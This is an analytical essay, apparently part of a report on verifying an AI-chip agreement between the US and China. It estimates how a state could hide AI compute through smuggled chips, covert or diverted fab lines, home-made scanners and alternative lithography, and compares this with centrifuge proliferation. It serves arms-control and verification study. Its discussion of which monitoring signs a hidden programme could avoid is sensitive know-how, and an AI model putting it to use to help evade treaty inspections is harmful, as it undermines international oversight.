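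Earlier estimates overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's method for counting dealers builds on that work, so the estimates are only partly independent. Counts of documented sales are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the total.

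Smuggled chips differ from a secret government project. They are hidden from American officials, but reselling them is legal in China and dealers advertise them openly. Most are probably spread among companies that the Chinese government could identify. To use them in breach of a treaty, the government would have to collect them or coordinate their owners without anyone reporting it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how large such a project could be in a supplement to *Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, the group thinks China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later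 detection. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, uses a hidden share of 1.5 percent, slightly above the top of that range. It reports the group's calculation that the hidden computers would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on the agreement also limiting the spread of better AI methods. If those methods leaked to the secret project, China could gain the advantage sooner with the same chips. The group says its members disagreed about this part of the analysis and remain very uncertain.

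### When a state would bother with a secret fab

A secret fab is a slow and expensive way to get chips for a state that can buy or divert them. The 56 chips that C4ADS found cost about $30,000 each, so 100,000 at that price would cost $3 billion. By 2025, the Japanese government had set aside more than three times that amount for Rapidus, which had not yet sold any 2-nanometre chips. A secret fab making 100,000 processors a year would need five years to match the 500,000 hidden chips in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and 15 years to match its median estimate.

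Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider the problem from the searcher's side, similarly think that if covert fabs ever became feasible, hidden data centres would already be the bigger problem, because they are smaller and harder to detect. This is probably right for the early years of an agreement. The comparison changes later, because a hidden stock of chips can only shrink as chips fail, while a fab can keep replacing them.

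A fab would also make sense if the state had few chips to hide, or if inspectors had traced nearly all of them when the agreement began. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of China's hidden chip stock is 15 times the smaller fab target, but a country that had bought only a few thousand AI chips could not reach 100,000 by diverting them.

A state whose fab is already running would have to justify only the risk of diverting a few days' production, not the cost of a new plant. One scanner at a yield of 50 percent could supply more than a million processors a year, enough to exceed the 500,000 hidden chips in about five months. Each year's output would need roughly a gigawatt of electricity, so the data centres would probably limit the project before the fab did.

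## Repeating the estimate for older chips

The smallest fab in the earlier estimate had an EUV scanner. No outsider has confirmed an EUV scanner in China, but Chinese manufacturers still make AI processors, because a fab can print almost as finely with DUV light by using many more steps. A state could also settle for less dense chips and use a 28-nanometre process, which the industry introduced around 2011.

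### Printing fine lines with DUV light

The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which keep a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the 193-nanometre light more sharply. Even so, a single exposure can only print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. To pack lines more closely, the fab deposits a film along both sides of each printed line, then removes the original line and leaves the film. This turns each line into two, and a second round turns the two into four.

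In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. The processor's closest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, which fits two rounds of doubling. The wires in the next two layers repeat every 38 and 40 nanometres, which fits one round.

Doubling produces long parallel lines, which the fab must then cut to length with further exposures. An analysis on SemiWiki of SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre processes counts one exposure and three cuts for one wiring layer, and three exposures and one cut for each of the two layers above it. *The Fab visualizations*, a weaker source, gives 30 to 34 exposures with DUV and roughly nine with EUV. It applies these numbers to a single layer, but they are more plausible as totals for the eight or so densest layers, since each layer needs about four exposures with DUV.

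If each extra exposure and the processing around it take a day, the 21 to 25 extra exposures add three or four weeks to a wafer's time in the fab, which slightly lengthens the warning time. Each exposure must also line up with the ones before it. An analyst quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) expects more alignment errors and defects than with EUV, and therefore lower yields.

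### What SMIC and Huawei make now

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* places N+3 in the 7-nanometre class, well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre one, but more of its layers would need two rounds of doubling. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than that process before the end of the decade.

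Estimates of capacity differ widely. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure measures capacity and the second measures output. Whichever figure is right, demand exceeds it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the same production lines, and TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity this year at 43 percent.

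Huawei's main AI processor for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and roughly half the performance of an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors of all types this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

The yield is the least certain number. An older Korean report, reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, forecast about 30 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes N+3 as unsuitable for data-centre processors because yields would be too low on such large dies. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking the die, which was about 665 square millimetres in the previous model, the 910C. In the simple defect model used earlier, a 30 percent yield on a 400-square-millimetre die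 means 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the yield would be only 14 percent for a die the size of the 910C's and 9 percent for one the size of the H100's.

Low yields might make the product unprofitable, but a government that wanted secret chips could simply process more wafers.

### 100,000 H100-equivalents at 7 nanometres

Each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, so a state needs 200,000 of them to reach the smaller target, and these contain 400,000 dies. The earlier formula gives 137 dies of this size per wafer, of which about 41 work if the yield is 30 percent. The fab must process about 9,700 wafers a year, or 810 a month. That is nearly three times the 280 needed for H100-class chips at a yield of 50 percent. If the yield were 15 percent, the fab would need to process 1,600 wafers a month.

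The choice of processor matters as much as the yield. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. That makes it the faster processor, but its larger dies would require about 2,700 wafers a month at the same defect density. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei's next model, the 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027. The 960DT may not reduce the number of wafers much, because Epoch AI expects most of the planned performance gains to come from putting more silicon in each package.

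If each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, 34 of them for the densest layers, and older machines print the coarsest layers, the 9,700 wafers need about 490,000 immersion exposures. At an assumed 200 wafers an hour and 85 percent uptime, one immersion scanner can make 1.5 million exposures a year, so the work takes a third of its time. One scanner is enough even if its real speed is half the assumed speed. The larger target of 1 million H100-equivalents would take four.

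Suppose each Ascend 950 draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and servers, which is the rate used earlier for an H100. The finished chips would then need 200 megawatts, twice as much as H100s with the same total performance. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 300 megawatts.

### The same target at 28 nanometres

Designers of large AI processors abandoned 28 nanometres years ago, so there is little to base an estimate on. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use from 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of the H100's rate. Those were integer operations, which need simpler circuits than the arithmetic normally used for training, so a training chip would need a larger die to reach the same fraction of an H100's performance. We therefore assume a die of 600 square millimetres that performs one twentieth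 as well as an H100 and draws 400 watts, including cooling and servers.

Meeting the target now takes 2 million chips. A wafer holds 86 of them, of which 52 work at a 60 percent yield. That yield corresponds to the same defect density as a 50 percent yield on the H100. The fab would have to process about 3,200 wafers a month. With 15 immersion exposures per wafer, this would use about 40 percent of one scanner's time.

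| | H100-class, 5 nm with EUV | Ascend 950, 7 nm with DUV | Assumed chip, 28 nm with DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of one processor | 1 H100 | 0.5 H100 | 0.05 H100 |
| Processors needed | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Dies in each processor | One of 814 mm² | Two of 400 mm² | One of 600 mm² |
| Assumed yield | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Wafers a month | 280 | 810 | 3,200 |
| Scanner time | 0.08 of an EUV scanner | 0.3 of an immersion scanner | 0.4 of an immersion scanner |
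| Power for the finished chips | 100 MW | 200 MW | 800 MW |

The last column depends almost entirely on the assumed performance. If the chip were only a fiftieth as fast as an H100 and used the same power, the fab would need 8,000 wafers a month and the data centres would draw 2 gigawatts.

The two older routes differ more when memory is considered along with wafer counts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get enough Chinese-made HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950s, so a secret batch of 200,000 would use more than four fifths of it. Huawei is fitting another 750,000 with slower memory that does not count as HBM, but SemiAnalysis considers such memory unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods.

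A 28-nanometre chip could probably do without HBM. The H100's memory transfers between 3 and 4 terabytes a second. A processor one twentieth as fast needs about a twentieth of that, less than 200 gigabytes a second, to stay equally busy. Huawei's slower memory already supplies 1,600 gigabytes a second. The owner would therefore need neither HBM nor the very dense packaging it requires, which are two of the scarcest supplies in the industry.

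### An easier fab and a larger data centre

The older processes make equipment much harder to trace. OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that every process at 40 nanometres or below depends on immersion scanners, so buying one is normal for a company that makes car chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that one ASML model still allowed into China, the NXT:1980, was capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Someone tracing these scanners could count them without knowing which process they were running.

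A 7-nanometre line needs more etching and deposition machines for each scanner than a 28-nanometre line does, because of the doubling. It also needs a newer type of transistor, with thin upright fins, which a 28-nanometre process does not use. Far more engineers have experience of running a 28-nanometre line.

The smaller target would not require a much larger building. At TSMC's ratio of 2 square metres of cleanroom per wafer of monthly capacity, 3,200 wafers a month would take up 6,400 square metres, which is within the 6,000 to 10,000 square metres estimated for a minimum fab. The larger target would require 8,100 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, or 32,000 at 28 nanometres, which is more than the capacity of one phase of TSMC's Fab 18. Hiding a building of that size would be about as hard as hiding a large commercial fab.

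Most of the extra burden falls on the data centre. The 28-nanometre chips would need 800 megawatts, nearly three times the supply to Huawei's large campus in Inner Mongolia. A state could divide the load among 160 sites of 5 megawatts each, but every site would need staff, a power connection and a fast link to the others.

The chips would also be harder to use. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend processors, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Coordinating 2 million slow chips would be harder still, because processors sit idle while they wait for data from one another. If only 20 percent of the chips' computing power did useful work, instead of the 40 percent assumed earlier, the same training run would need twice as many wafers and twice the electricity to finish in the same time.

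### Cover among ordinary fabs

China has far more fabs for older chips than for advanced ones. The OECD puts the country's capacity for mature logic, meaning chips at 20 nanometres or above, at 4.23 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, with another 0.81 million planned or under construction. In the 300-millimetre wafers used here, existing capacity is about 1.9 million a month for mature logic and 170,000 for advanced logic.

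Not all of that capacity could make 28-nanometre chips. Some lines are much older, and the OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under every type of chip it can make. But even a tenth of the total would be nearly 60 times what the 28-nanometre target requires. Particle News' *AI buildout supercharges China's chip industry at Semicon China* reports an industry estimate that China has 37 percent of the world's capacity between 22 and 40 nanometres in 2026, rising to 42 percent in 2028.

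Many of these fabs routinely change products. The OECD lists 244 fabs worldwide as capable of making mature logic chips, and about three quarters of them also make other kinds, such as power or analogue chips. By contrast, 96 percent of the 48 advanced logic fabs make nothing else. A change in what a mature fab buys or ships is therefore weak evidence that it is making a forbidden product.

The Chinese manufacturer Nexchip plans a fab for 55,000 wafers a month at 28 and 40 nanometres, according to TrendForce. The smaller target would take 6 percent of its capacity at 28 nanometres. A hidden 7-nanometre line making 810 wafers a month would need about 40,000 immersion exposures, compared with 825,000 for the fab's ordinary production, adding only 5 percent to the scanners' work. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and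 hikes wafer prices*), so even a busy manufacturer can have that much capacity to spare.

An inspector could look for the 7-nanometre wafers because they would pass through the immersion scanners more than three times as often as the others. But they would raise the fab's average only from 15 exposures per wafer to about 15.5, so the inspector would need records for individual batches.

The 7-nanometre line that Huali is preparing in Shanghai is a real example, though apparently commercial. According to a Reuters report reprinted in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, the line is in Fab 6 of Huali's parent company, Hua Hong. The company's website lists the fab as making 22- and 28-nanometre chips, but a source told Reuters that the Chinese designer Biren was using a 7-nanometre line for a prototype. Huali plans to process several thousand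 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. On the assumptions above, 3,000 wafers a month would supply about 370,000 H100-equivalents a year.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7-nanometre processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so Hua Hong did not have to develop the process alone. The public learned of the new line from people who knew about it. A satellite picture of Fab 6 would probably have looked much the same before and after, because the building, power supply, water treatment and staff were already there.

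For a state like China, a hidden line inside a lawful fab is therefore a more serious problem than a hidden building. The main limit on diverting machines to such a line is that lawful customers want the same machines. According to TrendForce, Hua Hong was running above 100 percent of its rated capacity in 2026, so a large diversion would leave some customers short. They might complain, but probably to the company or government that ordered the diversion.

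### If the threshold falls

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible if the threshold for a violation falls far enough. An agreement would have to lower that threshold as training methods improved, and a fab that made fewer or slower chips could be smaller and less complex. They still think searchers would lose track of hidden data centres first.

The older-chip estimates can be used to test both claims. The table shows what a state would need to complete a training run in one year at three of the proposed limits, assuming 40 percent utilisation.

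| Size of the run | H100-equivalents | 7 nm wafers | Power, 7 nm chips | 28 nm wafers | Power, 28 nm chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 7,700 | 160 MW | 31,000 | 630 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 77 | 1.6 MW | 310 | 6.3 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 8 | 0.16 MW | 31 | 0.6 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten are right about *complexity*, because a lower threshold lets a state use a simpler process. Their claim about *size* is more doubtful, because a fab that makes 77 wafers at 7 nanometres needs almost the same set of machines as one that makes 7,700. A state would also have little reason to build a secret fab for so few wafers, since a fab with a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month finishes 31 in about 25 minutes. As the threshold falls, a secret fab becomes easier to equip, but a state that can divert wafers from an ordinary fab has less need for one.

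Their conclusion that a fab is easier to find than the computers holds at the lower limits. The minimum fab draws between several and 20 megawatts, while the computers for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP draw 1.6 megawatts with 7-nanometre chips or 6.3 with 28-nanometre ones. Both figures for the computers are below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect data centres. At 10²⁷ FLOP, computers at a single site would be much easier to find than the fab, because they would draw 160 or 630 megawatts. The owner could still spread the computers over dozens of small sites, which is impossible with a production line.

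The estimate gives less support to another part of Koopmanschap and Barten's argument, that the tracking of new chips will keep working at any threshold because so few companies supply EUV scanners, HBM and advanced packaging. A 28-nanometre AI chip might need none of these, in which case monitors would have to cover the OECD's 244 mature logic fabs as well as the 48 advanced ones. If monitors missed a few batches of wafers a year, new chips would keep arriving, and hidden computers would be a problem throughout an agreement rather than only at the start, as Koopmanschap and Barten hope.

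A state would hardly need a fab for the smallest violations, because the world already has about a million untraced AI chips, far more than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires.

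## Repeating the estimate for home-made tools

The estimates for older chips still assumed foreign-made scanners, so somebody outside the country would have a record of each machine. A state that built its own scanners would leave no such record. Nuclear analysts have argued about a similar problem for over a decade, because many states have built their own centrifuges.

### Centrifuges without imports

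In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The requirements for building one have not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere.

Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that technology was once a barrier but slowly stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's count that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical resources and staff. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a slightly different figure from the same article, with 13 of 20 states succeeding without outside help. Both figures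 are about two thirds. Australia's project in the 1960s began with two engineers and had at most six researchers in its first three years.

American officials worried about this early on. Union Carbide advised the US Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be "too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The company thought even a relatively undeveloped country could build one, but would need help to do it quickly.

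*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. The size and power agree with the earlier estimate of 500 to 2,100 square metres and 31 to 340 kilowatts. The cost is about a five-hundredth of what Japan set aside for Rapidus.

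Home production also removes the need for foreign orders, such as Pakistan's for British inverters, that exposed earlier programmes. Kemp therefore wants governments to rely less on controlling technology and more on changing the reasons states want weapons. He does not propose abolishing the controls, because they still make high-performance centrifuges harder to get and further hinder states that run research badly, as Libya did and Iraq possibly did.

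The historical programmes show that small teams can make a centrifuge work, but not that a state can fill a plant with thousands of centrifuges and keep it secret. Several of the programmes were in countries such as Italy and Sweden, which never built weapons.

### Why states kept buying abroad

Montgomery replies in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that weak industries and the hope of a quick result led several states to seek centrifuge technology abroad. Pakistan had trouble making centrifuges at home, and A. Q. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. All three relied on Khan's designs and suppliers, which may have slowed them. Montgomery cites Kemp's own figures of six years for Pakistan's design and an average of two for simpler home-built ones. Western intelligence services also learned from the purchases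 which parts to watch for. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology on balance helped nonproliferation efforts.

The political scientist Gheorghe argued more broadly in 2019 that trade is important. Every state that has sought the bomb has used more than one route, and purchases from other countries contributed to eight of the ten successful programmes. Gheorghe's count includes reactors and plutonium plants, which are much harder to build alone than a simple centrifuge, so it only partly answers Kemp.

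Montgomery's point about weak industries directly challenges Kemp's claim, because it suggests that some states could not easily have built centrifuges alone. Otherwise, both replies describe what states have done and don't directly address Kemp's claim about what they could do. Neither side's evidence settles whether the next state will take a shortcut.

North Korea is the most important test. In 2013 Kemp and the arms control analyst Joshua Pollack presented evidence that the country was making, or learning to make, crucial centrifuge parts. Press Herald noted at the time that tracking imports had been one of the few ways to follow the country's nuclear programme. In a speech reported by Quartz, Pollack warned that outsiders following the programme could no longer "even reliably detect its expansion".

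David Albright and Olli Heinonen called these conclusions "likely incorrect, or at least overstated", according to DefenceTalk's *US Think Tank Disputes North Korea Nuclear Progress Report*. Albright's institute had learned that North Korea had recently imported restricted machine tools from China, and it suspected that another machine in published photographs came from Europe. According to The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013), the rebuttal was aimed mainly at the policy conclusions.

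The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a country can import a machine tool once and then make parts with it for years. An analyst who detected the import would learn that a workshop had a new capability, but not how many centrifuges it went on to produce. When North Korea later expanded, outsiders identified the new halls from satellite pictures and the state's own photographs. There is no public sign that evidence of purchases helped them.

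In the meantime, Kemp and Pollack had to find other evidence, so they searched North Korean journals, research reports and patents for work that a centrifuge programme would need. Because there was far too much to read, they used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and awards to workers to choose a handful of factories from thousands. Kemp told MIT News that no single finding was significant, but that many related ones from the same period could reveal a growing capability. Some findings showed industrial-scale production, while others showed only research.

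### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's attempt to build an EUV scanner is the closest equivalent in chipmaking. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. By December the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip.

The team in Shenzhen tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, then built one many times larger to get more power. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. It lags furthest behind ASML's machines in its optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors as good as those Zeiss supplies to ASML. A state institute in Changchun found a way to bring the light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

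The prototype is also not entirely home-made. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. Two of the people Reuters interviewed said the team used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners while a camera films each desk.

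Nobody outside the project's compound was supposed to know what the staff were building, or even that they were there. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers, but kept its own teams apart so that few employees knew how large the effort was.

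The press did not report on the finished prototype for roughly ten months. The project was secret for longer, perhaps for most of the six years since China began its recruitment drive in 2019. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Either ASML did not know about the machine, or it did not think producing light changed the forecast.

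The project was revealed by people who knew about it. Two of them described the prototype, and other sources confirmed some of the details, including the false names. Reuters also found public evidence that fit their account. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Changchun institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and government documents offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). An analyst could have inferred from this evidence that China was working hard on EUV, but not that it had a machine in Shenzhen.

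### Progress in 2026

By August 2026, nobody had publicly reported chips from the prototype. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, described it that month as an EUV prototype "with no chips". A few days later, Vogel (2026), in *Peking erzielt Durchbruch im Feldzug gegen Europas Chip-Vormacht*, wrote of decisive successes in China's effort to copy ASML. Both descriptions can be true if the successes are in building the machine and not yet in making chips with it.

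Huawei confirmed part of the story in October. Richard Yu, who heads its consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Yu gave no timetable, and Chinese chipmakers still rely on DUV machines.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has engineers who have done it before.

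A secret fab would not have to wait for a machine as good as ASML's. The smaller target of 100,000 H100-class processors a year takes about 3,300 wafers with 15 EUV exposures each, or roughly 50,000 exposures. A crude scanner that was out of order half the time would need to expose only 11 wafers an hour while running, about a seventh of the rate Patel gives for ASML's machines. If the yield were 20 percent instead of 50, it would need to expose 28 an hour. No commercial chipmaker would want such a slow machine, so Chinese EUV could matter to an inspector several years before it becomes competitive. The scanner would still have to align each layer accurately, and producing EUV light does not show that it can.

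### Chinese DUV scanners

China is further along with DUV. Its oldest scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, has sold machines for chips of about 90 nanometres and spent years developing an immersion scanner for 28 nanometres. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a newer Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, which has links to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips, though it might make 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures. Most of its parts were Chinese, but some came from abroad.

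Huawei has since taken a larger role. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that the company supports important lithography suppliers and helps connect them with chipmakers including SMIC. According to the later Financial Times report, a Chinese DUV scanner on Huawei's own lines used Zeiss lenses. Lenses therefore seem to be a weak point for DUV, as mirrors are for EUV.

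James puts the Chinese target at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Five machines would do almost nothing to free China's industry from imports, but a hidden fab needs far fewer. In the earlier estimates, making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year took about 490,000 immersion exposures at 7 nanometres or 580,000 at 28. A single scanner running 85 percent of the time would have to expose 66 wafers an hour at 7 nanometres or 77 at 28. That is well below the 200 assumed for an ASML machine, so one slower Chinese scanner could be enough.

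For a new machine, the 28-nanometre route is more believable than the 7-nanometre one. A scanner accurate enough for a single exposure at 28 nanometres may ruin most dies at 7 nanometres, where it has to print on the same layer four times.

For now, home-made scanners add little to what China could hide, because its fabs already have hundreds of ASML's DUV machines. Home-made scanners would matter more under an agreement that made China account for every imported one. Inspectors could check ASML's machines against the company's sales records, but they would have only the Chinese makers' records for the home-made ones.

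### Which signs disappear and which remain

The table compares what a searcher could still look for if a state made its own centrifuges or scanners.

| Sign | Home-made centrifuges | Home-made scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign orders | Possibly none for a simple design | Fewer, but still lenses, second-hand parts and some Japanese components |
| Shipping | No border crossing | No border crossing for the finished machine |
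| Service visits | None from abroad to begin with | Domestic engineers replace ASML's |
| Staff | A few dozen for a small plant | Thousands, across many companies and institutes |
| Specialised suppliers | Workshops that can also do ordinary work | A few optics and light-source institutes |
| Test sites | A small workshop | Production lines at SMIC and Huawei |
| Publications | Some journals and patents | Patents, research papers and job advertisements |

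The remaining signs appear early, since a state has to develop a scanner before it can equip a fab with one. China's recruitment drive began about six years before the prototype was ready. In principle, these signs give more warning than a delivery of imported tools, which might come only 18 to 28 months before a fab makes its first 100,000 processors.

But the early signs come from developing the tool, which China has a lawful reason to do. A patent on an EUV light source is equally likely whether the state plans a hidden fab or only open ones. Once the design works, a maker can build more scanners with much less research and recruitment, so an analyst who followed the first one's development for years might still miss the delivery of a later one.

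Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it, and a state can keep sensitive ones secret. Job advertisements appear sooner. Either source could help an analyst choose which institutes to watch, as propaganda and awards helped Kemp and Pollack choose factories in North Korea.

People are probably the best remaining source of information. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance each year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. A secret known to 1,000 people would have a 37 percent chance of lasting one year (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five. If only 100 people knew it, the chance of lasting five years would be 61 percent. The 0.1 percent is invented, but the example shows why the number of people who understand the project matters more than the number who work on it. Huawei separates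 its teams, which reduces how many people understand the project without reducing the workforce.

Kemp's argument applies least well to chips when the tools are home-made. A few dozen people can build a small centrifuge plant, while the EUV project has needed thousands and has still not produced a chip. But the leak to Reuters came after the machine was running. A large staff makes it likely that somebody will eventually talk, but not necessarily in time.

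Scanners are only part of a fab. A state that wanted to leave no records abroad would need domestic versions of about 200 tools, as well as masks, light-sensitive coatings and spare parts. China already makes many etching, deposition and cleaning machines, but a foreign supplier of any remaining tool or material could still notice an unexplained customer.

### Other ways to print circuits

A different printing method could avoid the need for ASML's kind of scanner. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats this as a speculative way for them to lose track of new chips. Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have historically taken decades to mature. Very capable AI might shorten the design work, but it would help less with physical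 steps such as making EUV mirrors, which takes Zeiss months.

According to the study, tracking would also become much harder if the supply chain became less concentrated. That could happen without any new method if Chinese companies succeed in copying the existing machines. Inspectors would then have a second set of suppliers to follow, and those suppliers would answer to the state under inspection.

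*Electron-beam writing* is the most mature alternative. It draws the pattern directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons, so it needs no mask. Mask makers and laboratories already use it, but it is slow. A typical coating needs about 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, and a wafer has an area of roughly 700 square centimetres. If the pattern covers half the wafer, a 10-nanoampere beam takes about a million seconds, or 12 days, to write one layer. Writing 50,000 layers a year would take more than 1,600 machines.

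Using many beams at once makes writing much faster. The Dutch company Mapper designed a machine with 65,000 beams to write about one wafer an hour. At that speed, eight machines running 70 percent of the time could write the fine layers for 100,000 processors a year. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 without putting such a machine into volume production, and ASML bought its technology. A state that revived the idea would have to solve the problems that stopped Mapper, though it would not need to make a profit.

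*Nanoimprint* presses a patterned stamp into a soft coating. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine and has described speeds of around 100 wafers an hour, so defects and alignment are bigger obstacles than speed. The stamp touches the wafer and can copy the same defect many times, and aligning dozens of layers is difficult. These problems are more serious for a large processor than for memory, which can use spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

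*Accelerator light sources* would produce EUV light from fast electrons instead of molten tin. In 2021 a team from Tsinghua University and German institutes demonstrated the principle behind one design at an electron storage ring in Berlin. The Tsinghua researchers hope to produce more than a kilowatt of EUV light from a ring 100 to 150 metres around. An American company, xLight, plans to connect a different kind of accelerator to a scanner by 2028. Neither project has published a rate for finished wafers. An accelerator replaces only the light source, so the fab would still need the mirrors that have held back the Shenzhen prototype. It would also need a much larger and more unusual building.
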